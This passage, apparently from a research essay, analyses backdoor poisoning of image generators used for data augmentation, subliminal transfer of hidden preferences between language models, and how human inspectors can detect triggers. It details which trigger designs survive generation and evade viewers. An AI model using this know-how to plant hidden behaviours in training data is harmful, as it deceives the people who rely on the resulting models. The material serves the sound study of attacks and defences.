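But a person who saw the triggered 0 labeled 1 would say that the label was wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, use "clean-label" more strictly, requiring each poisoned image and its label to look consistent to a human. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, similarly define a clean-label attack as one that adds the trigger to images of the target class and keeps their true labels, while a *dirty-label* attack adds it to images of other classes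 and changes their labels to the target class.

The poisoned DAGAN fits neither of Xiang and colleagues' descriptions. It isn't a dirty-label attack as they define it, because nobody changed a label. But the classifier still receives a triggered picture of one class with the label of another, as it would in a dirty-label attack. Rance and colleagues partly concede this when they note that the images may lie outside the range that benign augmentation would produce.

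The two meanings differ because a label is both an entry in a file and a statement about a picture. The poisoned generator leaves the entry unchanged but produces a picture that the label describes incorrectly.

A user who looked for altered labels would find nothing, but comparing the labels with the images could expose the attack. Turner and colleagues tried such a comparison on Gu and colleagues' attack, using a training set that contained 100 poisoned photographs. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to find the training images whose labels it gave the lowest probability. The 300 lowest-scoring images included more than 20 of the poisoned ones, which looked clearly mislabelled. The method doesn't depend on why an image and its label don't match, so it might well work on the DAGAN's images too, although Turner and colleagues didn't test it on a poisoned generator.

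Lu and colleagues dismiss dirty-label poisoning as ineffective for diffusion-based augmentation, arguing that the mismatch between image and label would be obvious. That objection holds only if somebody checks the images against their labels. The mismatch didn't stop the MNIST classifier from learning the backdoor, and it probably made the backdoor easier to learn.

Turner and colleagues' experiments suggest why. They repeated Gu and colleagues' attack on photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs, but put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, so that every label was correct. The attack almost stopped working. Even with the trigger on 25% of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible targets. An airplane with the trigger in the corner still has wings, so a classifier can learn to recognise it from those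 and mostly ignore the trigger. But when an image of a 0 has the trigger and the label 1, nothing else in the image points to 1, so the classifier has to use the trigger. An attacker who wants every image to match its label therefore needs another way to make the classifier depend on the trigger.

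## Generated data that look correct and still pass on hidden behaviour

The poisoned DAGAN's images didn't match their labels, and classifiers trained on them were much less accurate. Either problem could have exposed it. Lu and colleagues avoided both with a diffusion model. When a user requests an airplane, the model generates one with a trigger in it, but it generates ordinary images for all other requests. Every label is correct, so comparing the images with their labels would not reveal the attack.

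Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant, because a classifier can learn from the object and mostly ignore the trigger. Lu and colleagues borrowed four triggers from earlier clean-label attacks, which address this problem in different ways. SIG covers the whole picture with stripes that get lighter and darker like a wave. Turner and colleagues' LC first distorts the object to make it hard to recognise, so the trigger becomes the better clue. Narcissus and COMBAT use a stand-in classifier to search for a faint pattern that works well as a trigger. COMBAT's pattern differs from image to image, so Lu and colleagues also made a variant, U-COMBAT, that puts the same pattern on every image.

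### Results on CIFAR-10

Lu and colleagues added the trigger to every airplane image in CIFAR-10, left the other nine classes unchanged, and trained a diffusion model from scratch on the result. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 images, half real and half synthetic. These included 5,000 real airplanes without the trigger and 5,000 generated ones that were supposed to have it, a poison share of 5%.

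In this training set, stripes appear only on airplanes, so they predict the label perfectly. The 2022 generator produced zeros that carried the trigger and were labelled 1, which forced the classifier to give the trigger priority over the digit's shape. Here the stripes and the object never indicate different labels during training, so it isn't obvious in advance which the classifier will follow when an attacker puts stripes on a cat.

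The table shows the attack success rate for each trigger. For the "direct" column, Lu and colleagues put the trigger on real training images at the same poison share, without a generator. For the last column, only half of the airplanes in the generator's training data had the trigger.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, with generator | Attack success rate, direct | Attack success rate, through the generator | Through the generator, half of the airplanes |
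|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.53% | – | – | – |
| SIG | 94.20% | 96.80% | 99.61% | 76.30% |
| LC | 94.39% | 67.27% | 72.19% | 14.13% |
| Narcissus | 94.15% | 98.79% | 63.29% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT | 94.30% | 97.72% | 75.03% | 63.51% |
| U-COMBAT | 94.17% | 97.72% | 79.80% | 65.22% |

The stripes determined the classifier's prediction almost every time, yet the poisoning lowered its clean accuracy by only a third of a point. A user would probably have been pleased with this generator, because it raised accuracy by 0.4 points over the 93.8% reached by training on the real images alone. A clean generator would have raised it by 0.7 points, but the user would have needed a clean copy of the same generator to notice the difference.

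SIG did slightly better through the generator than directly, possibly because the training set contained twice as many triggered images. Both tests used the same share of poisoned images, but the training set was twice as large with the generator.

The more finely detailed triggers did much worse through the generator, with Narcissus losing 35 points and COMBAT 23. Lu and colleagues describe the attack as comparable in effect to a conventional backdoor attack, which is true of SIG and LC but not of Narcissus and COMBAT. They don't report how often a classifier without the backdoor gives the target class to triggered images. The larger figures are too high to be chance, but LC's 14.13% might be little better than chance.

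Poisoning only half of the airplanes weakened the attack through the generator more than the direct attack. SIG fell by 23 points through the generator, but by only 5 points, to 91.43%, when the trigger was on real images. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the generator reproducing the trigger less consistently when it is trained on both plain and triggered airplanes. The generator has to learn the trigger from examples and may learn it badly, while an attacker who poisons real images knows exactly what each one contains.

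The attack also worked when real images were scarce, which is when people most want a generator. One test gave the classifier five real photographs and 800 synthetic ones for each class. The synthetic images raised clean accuracy by more than 10%, and the backdoor still passed to the classifier. In another test, Lu and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of CLIP, an existing network trained to match pictures with captions. The attack success rate reached 64.5% with U-COMBAT and 60.3% with SIG, so SIG's stripes aren't the most effective trigger in every setting.

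### Poisoning an existing text-to-image model

Training a large generator from scratch takes a lot of computing time, so people usually *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it a little further. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in about an hour on one graphics card. Training a comparable model from scratch took 393 hours of graphics-card time, although that model covered 200 classes instead of ten. The target class was "golf ball", one of the ten classes in ImageNet-10, their set of larger photographs.

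Ordinary fine-tuning failed. With the COMBAT trigger, the attack success rate was only 2.5%, and the pictures were poor. Such a fine pattern was hard to teach to the pretrained model, and it also leaked into pictures of the other classes. Leakage ruins the attack because a trigger that appears on every class doesn't help to predict any of them.

Lu and colleagues then changed both the trigger and the training objective. The attack success rate rose to 46.5% with U-COMBAT and was 63.7% with SIG. Clean accuracy was 85.2% and 84.8% respectively, compared with 86.5% for a clean fine-tuned generator and 82.4% without generated images. Neither of the two published defences they tried on the classifiers stopped the attack.

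Lu and colleagues measured these attack success rates in fine-tuning tests that used stronger triggers on the test images than the ones they had trained the generator on. The SIG trigger was a quarter stronger and the COMBAT-type trigger was two and a half times as strong, though their appendix describes the test triggers as "slightly stronger". The figures therefore don't show how the classifiers would respond to the original, fainter triggers, for which the rates would presumably be lower.

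### Why generators lose faint detail

A trigger on a correctly labelled image can be easy to see. Aiken and colleagues built a diffusion model that sometimes adds a bright magenta square to images of one class without changing what the image shows. They chose a conspicuous square so that a program could count it easily, and it appeared in about 9% to 13% of the images of that class. They suggest that even someone who looked through the images might not be suspicious, because each one would match its label, but a magenta square seems likely to raise suspicion. An attacker who expected the user to open the images would want a fainter trigger, but generators are bad at reproducing faint patterns.

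One reason is that Stable Diffusion works on compressed pictures. One network turns the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion steps run on that grid, and another network turns the result back into pixels. According to *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, this design greatly reduces the computation needed. A colour picture 256 pixels wide and high contains 196,608 numbers, but its compressed version contains only 4,096, so compression discards much of the fine detail.

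Averaging neighbouring pixels has a similar effect. Suppose a trigger changes the brightness of four pixels in a row by +10, +10, −10 and −10. Averaging them in pairs gives +10 and −10, so the pattern survives. If the changes are +10, −10, +10 and −10, both averages are zero and the pattern disappears, although it was just as strong. Averaging therefore tends to preserve broad stripes and remove fine-grained triggers.

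The other reason is denoising. At each step the model removes what it predicts is noise, and a faint, fine-grained trigger looks a lot like noise. Lu and colleagues write that such triggers weaken with each step and often disappear from the finished picture.

The training formula also makes a faint pattern cheap to ignore. Recall that the network sees a noisy image xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε and has to predict the noise ε. Predicting the noise amounts to guessing the clean picture x₀, because each can be worked out from the other. Suppose the network's guess is perfect except that it leaves out the trigger pattern d. Rearranging the formula shows that its prediction of the noise is then wrong by √(aₜ / (1 − aₜ)) · d, so the loss is

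aₜ / (1 − aₜ) · ‖d‖²

where ‖d‖² is the sum of the squared changes that the trigger makes to the pixels. If the trigger is half as strong, the loss from leaving it out is only a quarter as large. When the image is very noisy, aₜ is close to zero, so leaving out the trigger costs almost nothing.

The results broadly fit this account. The CIFAR-10 generator worked directly on pixels, so compression can't explain why Narcissus and COMBAT lost so much there, but denoising could. Lu and colleagues also trained, from scratch, a generator that uses compression and tested it on ImageNet-10. Even SIG was less effective through this generator than when applied directly, falling from 75.6% to 66.8%, while U-COMBAT fell from 74.5% to 51.6%. Compression may be why SIG did worse than on CIFAR-10, although the images and the classifier also differed.

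Faintness alone doesn't predict how well a trigger will survive. SIG changes a pixel by up to 40 of the 255 brightness steps, Narcissus by up to 16 and COMBAT by up to 10, yet COMBAT survived the generator better than Narcissus, so the shape of the pattern matters as well as its strength. For a single trigger, the trade-off is between strength and invisibility. Lu and colleagues used LC at a quarter of its full strength to keep it invisible, and note that full strength works better.

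### Did the poisoned generator's images get worse?

Lu and colleagues report that the poisoned generators scored close to a clean generator on two standard measures of quality. One, the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), runs real and generated images through a fixed network and compares the overall statistics of its internal numbers. On CIFAR-10, the clean generator's FID was 9.03 and the poisoned generators' ranged from 8.99 to 9.47, where lower is better, so the claim holds for FID.

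But FID isn't a very sensitive test here. Lu and colleagues calculated it over all ten classes at once, and nine had no trigger. They give this as the main reason the scores barely changed. A score for the airplanes alone might have changed much more.

The *Inception Score* uses only the generated images. A fixed classifier assigns each image x a set of class probabilities p(y|x), and p(y) is the average of these over all the images. The score is

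exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is the average over the images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image but gives different answers for different images, which people usually take as a sign of clear and varied pictures.

This score did change, from 10.03 for the clean generator to 16.01 for the one with SIG, and those values are hard to call close. It also rose with U-COMBAT (13.98), COMBAT (13.39) and Narcissus (11.98), and fell only with LC (9.41). When half of the airplanes had the stripes, the score was 13.18, about midway between the clean and fully poisoned generators, so the rise probably isn't an accident of one training run.

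Real CIFAR-10 photographs have an Inception Score of only a little over 11, so a generator's score of 16 can't mean that its images are better than real ones, even though a higher score normally counts as an improvement. The stripes may make the scoring network classify images with a confidence that is rare for ordinary pictures, but the rise is surprisingly large for a change to one class in ten, and Lu and colleagues don't explain it. On ImageNet-10, the score hardly changed when they trained the generator from scratch, and it fell from 11.05 to about 9.9 when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion.

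### Adding a faint trigger during generation

*InvLBA*, an attack by Xiang and colleagues, keeps a trigger faint while preserving most of its effect. It uses an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion, so the trigger isn't hidden in the generator's weights. Partway through generation, the software running the generator changes the compressed picture by fixed amounts, and the remaining steps turn the result into a finished image. The attacker must therefore control that software or supply the finished images. Someone who read the software could find the step that makes the change. For a generator with tampered weights, the study is evidence only about how visible an effective trigger has to be.

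The first experiment added existing triggers to finished generated images. No denoising or compression followed, so the triggers stayed intact, but most of them still worked less well than on real images. Across six small datasets, COMBAT's average attack success rate fell from 22.70% on real images to 7.86% on generated ones, and Narcissus's fell from 25.31% to 18.35%. These attacks were already weak on real images, perhaps because several of the datasets had only 100 images per class.

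To explain the drop, Xiang and colleagues added triggers to images of the target class and measured how much probability a clean classifier still gave to the correct class. A low probability means that the trigger has obscured the object's own features, so a classifier in training would have to rely more on the trigger. On their version of ImageNet-10, the probability was 0.33 for real images and 0.45 for generated ones, which fits the explanation. But on a dataset of pet photographs, the two values were almost the same, 0.29 and 0.30, and COMBAT still fell from 18.08% to 4.40%, so something else must contribute to the drop.

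InvLBA reached an average attack success rate of 71.74% with the trigger on 20% of the target class, and clean accuracy barely fell. The rate was 98.27% on the small version of CIFAR-10 but only 39.91% on a dataset with 196 types of car. For these tests, Xiang and colleagues tuned the trigger on a classifier of the same design as the victim's. When the designs differed, the rate ranged from 50.00% to 98.19%. People picked out the altered images no better than chance, even after the researchers had told them what triggers look like.

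Faint triggers can therefore work well on generated images. The losses in Lu and colleagues' experiments seem to come largely from requiring the generator to memorize the trigger and reproduce it each time.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

A suitable program could in principle find a faint trigger in an image, because the image still contains it. With text, however, Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that behaviour can pass from one model to another through data that never mention it, which they named *subliminal learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student, another copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers they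 had trained to behave harmfully also passed on that behaviour.

The student prefers owls without any trigger, so this isn't a backdoor. But the result shows that people can check every item in a dataset, find each one correct, and still not know what a model will learn from it.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary sentences instead of lists of numbers, which are unusual training data. They had a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes magnify small objects. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and they kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to the animal. They then trained one student model on these paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. Comparing the two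 students separates the effect of the teacher's preference from any effect of training on paraphrases in general.

The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison student did, and the difference for eagles was 11.1 points. The effect was weaker for the other three animals: 2.6 points for elephants, 2.1 for wolves, and 3.6 for owls, though the owl difference could have been chance.

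Gisler and colleagues also had the teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted its favourite animal, such as ones calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect, which suggests that reading about dolphins was not enough to cause this. The dolphin-loving teacher also seems to have softened too few insults to matter. A third model flagged 1% to 2% of the paraphrased insults that had passed the first check, and when Gisler and colleagues read those, they found softened or reversed insults in only about 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases. But no person checked whether the paraphrases were faithful in general, and Gisler and colleagues say they can't rule out subtle differences in meaning. They also used a single small model, GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student.

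### The dispute over the cause

Teacher and student usually have to start from the same model for a preference to pass between them through generated numbers. This suggests that the signal depends on how that particular model works. A language model uses the same weights to choose numbers and to talk about owls, so telling it to love owls may also make some numbers slightly more likely. A student that starts with the same weights can match those numbers by becoming a little more like a model that loves owls. Researchers have proposed several more specific versions of this idea and disagree about which is right.

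Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced the effect to the way people usually fine-tune these models. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA*, a cheaper method, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with

W = W₀ + (α / r) · B · A

where B is a table with r columns, A is a table with r rows, and α is a fixed number that sets the size of the correction. The number r is the *rank*. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 65,536.

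When Nief and colleagues varied the rank, the effect was weak at very low and at high ranks and stronger in between. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The preference also depended on the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation. In one experiment, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty prompt. The prompt acted somewhat like a trigger, although nobody had planted one. A user who tested the student under a different prompt could easily have missed the preference.

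*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect doesn't require LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, the results at low ranks were no longer weak, and the effect was strongest at rank 1. With about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1, but only 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

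More data strengthened the effect only if the examples were new. At the higher ranks, training forty times on the same 10,000 lists had a weaker effect than training twice on the larger set. Feng and colleagues think that anything that pushes a student towards a simple solution strengthens the effect. A student can memorise a small set of lists, but for a large set it is simpler to become more like the teacher, including its preference for cats. They found that penalising large changes to the weights, which people often do to prevent side effects from fine-tuning, also strengthened the effect.

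This refutes the claim that subliminal learning is only an artefact of LoRA, but it doesn't refute the finding about system prompts, because Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the same prompt they had used in training. In their experiments, the same lists had almost no effect under one training method and a large effect under another, so a dataset can't be judged safe without considering how a model will be trained on it.

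Passing on a hidden behaviour may not require a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on random numbers and changed the models' favourite animals by leaving certain numbers out of the training loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. The result is preliminary, but if it holds up, nobody could tell from the numbers alone which animal they would make a model prefer.

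Security depends heavily on whether the data can influence any model or only a close relative of the teacher. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed preferences between different models through ordinary-looking answers. But according to Feng and colleagues, people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in that text.

### Subliminal learning and images

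Two studies from November 2026 extend subliminal learning to images. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* reports that training on an unrelated visual task can pass hidden preferences between models that handle both pictures and text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, the researchers trained a student model on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, then used the student to process the user's text in the image generator Qwen-Image. The generator drew cats more often than before. Preferences for a colour or an art style didn't carry over to the pictures.

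Neither result shows that an image classifier can pick up a backdoor from pictures that contain no trigger. The classifiers in Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment started from random weights and had a different design from the generator, so they lacked the shared starting point that subliminal learning usually needs. A pretrained model fine-tuned on images from a closely related model could have that shared starting point, but this case seems to be untested for image backdoors.

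## What a person can find by looking at generated images

A poisoned generator passes on its backdoor through the images it produces, which a person can inspect. Inspection exposes the attack only if the person's sample includes a poisoned image, the trigger is visible in it, and the person recognises the trigger as a sign of tampering. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others hold. For example, a large sample doesn't help a person find an invisible trigger, and a person can see a logo without wondering why it is there.

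### How many images to open

Let q be the poison share of the images that the generator produces. An image picked at random is clean with probability 1 − q, so n such images are all clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them is poisoned is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a user passes every MNIST training image once through the 2022 generator of Rance and colleagues, with p = 0.5. About 11.2% of the images are 1s, and the generator should turn half of these into triggered zeros, so q, the share of triggered images, is about 5.6%. A random sample of 52 images then has a 95% chance of including a triggered one. If the user looks only at images labelled 1, five are enough for a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵), because half of those images are poisoned.

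In the CIFAR-10 test by Lu and colleagues, every generated airplane was supposed to carry the trigger. Airplanes made up a tenth of the generated images, so a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the user samples from the finished training set instead, half of which is real photographs, the same chance requires 59 images.

These figures assume that the generator adds the trigger as often as its training data did, which may not be true. At p = 0.25, the formula gives 106 images for the 2022 generator, but that generator probably added the trigger less often than it should have. A user would have to open between 22 and 32 images of the relevant class for a 95% chance of seeing Aiken and colleagues' magenta square, which their generator added only occasionally.

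The sample also has to be random. People often keep training images in one folder per class, so the first 52 files in a folder all belong to the same class. If that isn't the target class, a person learns nothing about the attack from them. If the whole target class is poisoned, opening one image from each of the ten classes is better, because one of them is certain to contain the trigger.

A user has to check more images when there are more classes. With 196 types of car and one type fully poisoned, a random sample needs 586 images for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, while checking one image of each type takes only 196. This advantage nearly disappears if only some images of the target class are poisoned. At the 20% that Xiang and colleagues used, a user needs 14 images of each type for the same chance, or 2,744 in all, compared with almost 3,000 in a random sample. Only about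 one training image in a thousand carried the trigger on this dataset, but the attack still partly worked.

An attacker can gain something by making triggered images rare when there are many classes. But a generator that poisons classifiers has to produce some of these images in ordinary use, because the classifier can learn the backdoor only from them. A generator backdoor that activates only on a special input would not appear in an ordinary sample, but it wouldn't reach the classifier either. The attack also tends to weaken as triggered images become rarer within the target class. Lu and colleagues' attack success rates all fell when they poisoned only half of the airplane images.

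Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, found a similar trade-off with a different kind of attack. They blended a company logo into the training pictures of a text-to-image model, which then drew the logo even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The logo appeared in 45.00% of the model's images when every training picture contained it, and in 10.50% when a quarter of them did. Even at the lower share, someone who opened 11 random training pictures would have had a 96% chance of opening at least one with the logo. An attacker who wants to evade this kind of check gains more by making the trigger faint than by making it rare.

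### Which triggers people can see

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) designed a trigger that warps the whole image very slightly instead of adding anything to it. They expected people to be good at spotting something that doesn't belong in a picture but bad at noticing small changes of shape.

Nguyen and Tran took 25 photographs of German traffic signs, made a poisoned copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. Nguyen and Tran repeated the test with four older triggers, collecting 2,000 answers for each of the five. They told the participants beforehand how each attack worked and what to look for.

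| Trigger | Poisoned images judged genuine | Genuine images judged poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Second picture blended in | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% |

Counting both kinds of mistake, people were wrong about 28.0% of the images in the warping test and at most 7.7% in the others. Participants caught 61.4% of the warped images, so Nguyen and Tran overstate the result when they conclude that humans can't detect them. Among the images caught most often, one showed a round sign that wasn't quite round, and another showed a sign with a slightly curved right edge. Warping may be unusually easy to spot in traffic signs because they have exact shapes, unlike handwritten digits, where a slight bend looks normal.

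The stripes matter most for generators because SIG, the striped trigger, was the most effective in Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, and Nguyen and Tran's participants hardly ever missed it. The stripes may not have been equally strong in the two studies, and nobody showed Lu and colleagues' generated airplanes to a panel of viewers. Still, the results suggest that an attacker may have to accept a less reliable trigger to get one that people overlook.

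A viewer who catches only some of the poisoned images can make up for it by looking at more. If d is the chance that the viewer catches a poisoned image when it comes up, the chance of catching at least one in n images is

1 − (1 − q·d)ⁿ

In the MNIST example, 5.6% of the images are poisoned. If a person recognizes only 61.4% of warped images, the number they need to view for a 95% chance of spotting at least one rises from 52 to 86, which is still a manageable number.

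False alarms are more of a problem. At the same rates, a viewer who looked at 1,000 images would flag about 35 of the 56 poisoned ones but also about 164 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in six would be poisoned. For SIG's stripes, it would be about two in three. The user can often tell whether a flagged image is a false alarm by generating twenty more images of the same class, since an accidental flaw is unlikely to recur in the same form.

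Looking at more images stops helping when d is close to zero, as it seems to have been in Xiang and colleagues' human test. They asked 20 people to pick the poisoned image from groups of one poisoned and four clean images, with 200 groups from each of three datasets. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. The participants were wrong 80.78% of the time on small CIFAR-10 pictures, 80.43% on larger photographs and 79.45% on cars.

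This is stronger evidence of invisibility than the warping test. Nguyen and Tran's participants could answer "genuine" whenever they were unsure, so some of their misses may reflect caution. Xiang and colleagues' participants had to choose one image in every group, and they still did no better than chance. But their generator did not have to reproduce the trigger from its own weights, and one that did might draw it more weakly or more visibly.

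### Why rare triggers are easier to miss

In Nguyen and Tran's test, half of the images were poisoned, and the participants knew that some would be. A user checking a generator might see one poisoned image in twenty, and most users will never see any, since most generators are presumably clean. Psychologists have studied how people search for rare targets, mainly because airport screeners and radiologists do this in their work.

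People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare. In the first experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old breast scans to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but they were spread out so that only about 1% of all the scans the radiologists read did. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of the fourteen radiologists read the same 100 scans in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic,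 so those seven were not too faint to see. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the second was a study, but one would expect them to be more careful with scans they believed came from real patients.

A person's answers in such a task depend on two things. *Sensitivity* is how well the person can tell the two kinds of image apart, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the person wants before raising an alarm. Psychologists calculate sensitivity as

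d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. (This d′ is separate from the d in the formula above.) For the warped traffic signs, the hit rate was 61.4% and the false-alarm rate 17.4%, which gives a d′ of about 1.23. Suppose the same people became more reluctant to raise an alarm, so that they flagged only 5% of the clean images. With d′ unchanged, they would catch only about 34% of the warped ones. In the MNIST example, the number of images needed for a 95% chance of catching one would then rise from 86 to 157.

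This shift usually happens when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more likely to answer that no target was present, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. In most of the experiments, between 2% and 5% of the displays contained a target, which is close to the poison shares above. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

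The shift was also larger when the experimenters told people after every answer whether it was right. A user who looks through generated images gets no such feedback, so the effect should be weaker, but it probably doesn't disappear. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 60 people who got no feedback as they searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. They still missed more targets when 10% of the displays had one than when half did.

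Dewis and colleagues regularly asked the participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. If boredom is the main cause, it may not much affect a user who looks at 52 images, but it will probably affect one who looks at 3,000 pictures of cars.

People miss some targets because they never look at the part of the image that contains them. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search* cites an estimate that 24% to 36% of missed targets in breast scans lie in areas that the radiologist never searched. Showing people the parts of an image one after another improved their accuracy. A person checking a picture of an airplane will naturally look at the airplane, but many triggers sit in a corner. Missing part of the image is less of a problem with MNIST digits,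 which are small enough to see at a glance.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that many attempts to reduce this effect have failed. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could regularly insert known cases to measure how many their staff miss. The user of a generator could do the same by stamping a pattern on a few images and asking a colleague to inspect them. This would estimate d, but only for patterns like the stamped one.

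All the searchers in these experiments knew what they were looking for, whether a T, a weapon or a tumour. Someone checking for a backdoor doesn't know whether the trigger is a square, a set of stripes or a tint, which presumably makes the search harder.

### Seeing a trigger without recognising it

People may see a planted logo without recognising it as suspicious. Jang and colleagues showed people 25 training pictures with a blended-in logo and 25 untouched ones, and asked whether each was suitable for training and whether anyone had manipulated it. People rarely flagged the blended logos, but easily spotted logos pasted on at random places. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave people a copy of the logo and asked whether it was present in images that the poisoned model had generated, and people found it. The two tests used different pictures, so they aren't strictly comparable,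 but the logos were evidently not too faint to see. A logo on a backpack looks normal, so people have no reason to object to it unless they know that it keeps turning up.

A smear or a patch of odd texture that would need an explanation in a real photograph is also easier to dismiss in a generated image, because generators often make such mistakes. A trigger that the generator has copied badly will look even more like an ordinary flaw. Xiang and colleagues argue that these artefacts make triggers harder to identify in generated images than in natural ones. This is plausible, but they didn't run their human test on natural photographs for comparison, so how much artefacts matter is unknown.

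How a person views the images can make up for some of this. Without its label, a triggered zero from the 2022 generator looks like a normal zero with a few odd pixels, which the viewer may well take for a generator error. Showing the label reveals that the zero is labelled as a 1. The mismatch would be clearer still if the viewer put each generated image next to the one it came from, since a generator that is supposed to vary a 1 should never return a 0. A single mismatch could be an accident, but if the viewer laid out all the images labelled 1 in a grid, about half of them would be zeros with the same mark in the same place, which would be hard to explain as accidental.

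Lu and colleagues' airplane images have correct labels, but sorting images by label can still help a viewer spot a suspicious pattern. Stripes on one airplane might look like a flaw in the generator, and so might stripes in a mixed grid, where only about one picture in ten has them. With a grid of airplanes next to a grid of ships, a viewer could see that all the airplanes have stripes and none of the ships do. A flaw in the generator's design would probably affect every class.

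Jang and colleagues found some evidence that looking at images in groups helps. When GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that could read images, checked pictures one by one, it rejected those with blended logos hardly more often than untouched ones. When they gave it several pictures at once and asked about the whole set, it could pick out the repeated pattern. After finding the logo in one picture, it also kept finding it in later ones. They didn't try this with people or measure how often it works.

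A pattern shared by all the images of a class can also arise by accident. For example, the photographs of one class may all have come from an agency that prints its name in the corner, and a generator trained on them would learn to draw the name. This is still a concern, because a classifier could learn to rely on the agency's name just as it would on a planted trigger.

### Comparing with clean images

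Nguyen and Tran's participants had an advantage because the original of every poisoned photograph was somewhere in the same set of 50. Comparing a picture with its original can reveal even a very faint change. *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking* (2026) shows this for watermarks, which are faint marks that a program hides in a picture to carry a message. Subtracting the original from the marked picture leaves the mark, along with traces of the picture caused by the program's errors. The errors differ between pictures while much of the mark may not, so averaging the subtraction results from several pictures can make the mark clearer. Averaging five was enough to remove most of the traces.

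This is because if each difference is d + eᵢ, where d is now the shared pattern and eᵢ is an unrelated error in picture i, then averaging s of them leaves d unchanged and shrinks the typical error by a factor of √s. With five pictures, the error falls to about 45% of its original size.

The user of a generator usually has no clean original to subtract from a generated image. Even a clean generator of the same design, trained separately, would produce different airplanes. A DAGAN does start from an original image, but its output is supposed to differ from that image.

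The user often has real photographs of the same class. They could average all the generated airplanes, do the same with the real ones, and look at the difference between the two averages. In CIFAR-10, the brightness of a given pixel typically varies by about 60 of the 255 steps from one image to the next. This variation shrinks to about 6 steps in an average of 100 generated images, and to less than one in an average of 5,000. SIG's stripes, at up to 40 steps, should stand out clearly even in the average of 100. A fixed pattern of 10 steps might show up in the average of 5,000, if the generator had reproduced it faithfully.

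None of these studies tried averaging images from a poisoned generator. Averaging would fail against a pattern that changes from image to image, as COMBAT's does, and probably against a slight warp, because it blurs the shapes that the warp distorts. Images from clean generators also differ from real photographs on average, perhaps in colour or contrast, so the user would have to look for a difference that appears in only one class.

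### What a clean-looking sample justifies believing

Suppose a person looks at n random images and sees nothing wrong. The formula for catching a trigger also gives an upper limit on how common the trigger could be. At 95% confidence, the poison share is below roughly

3 / (n·d)

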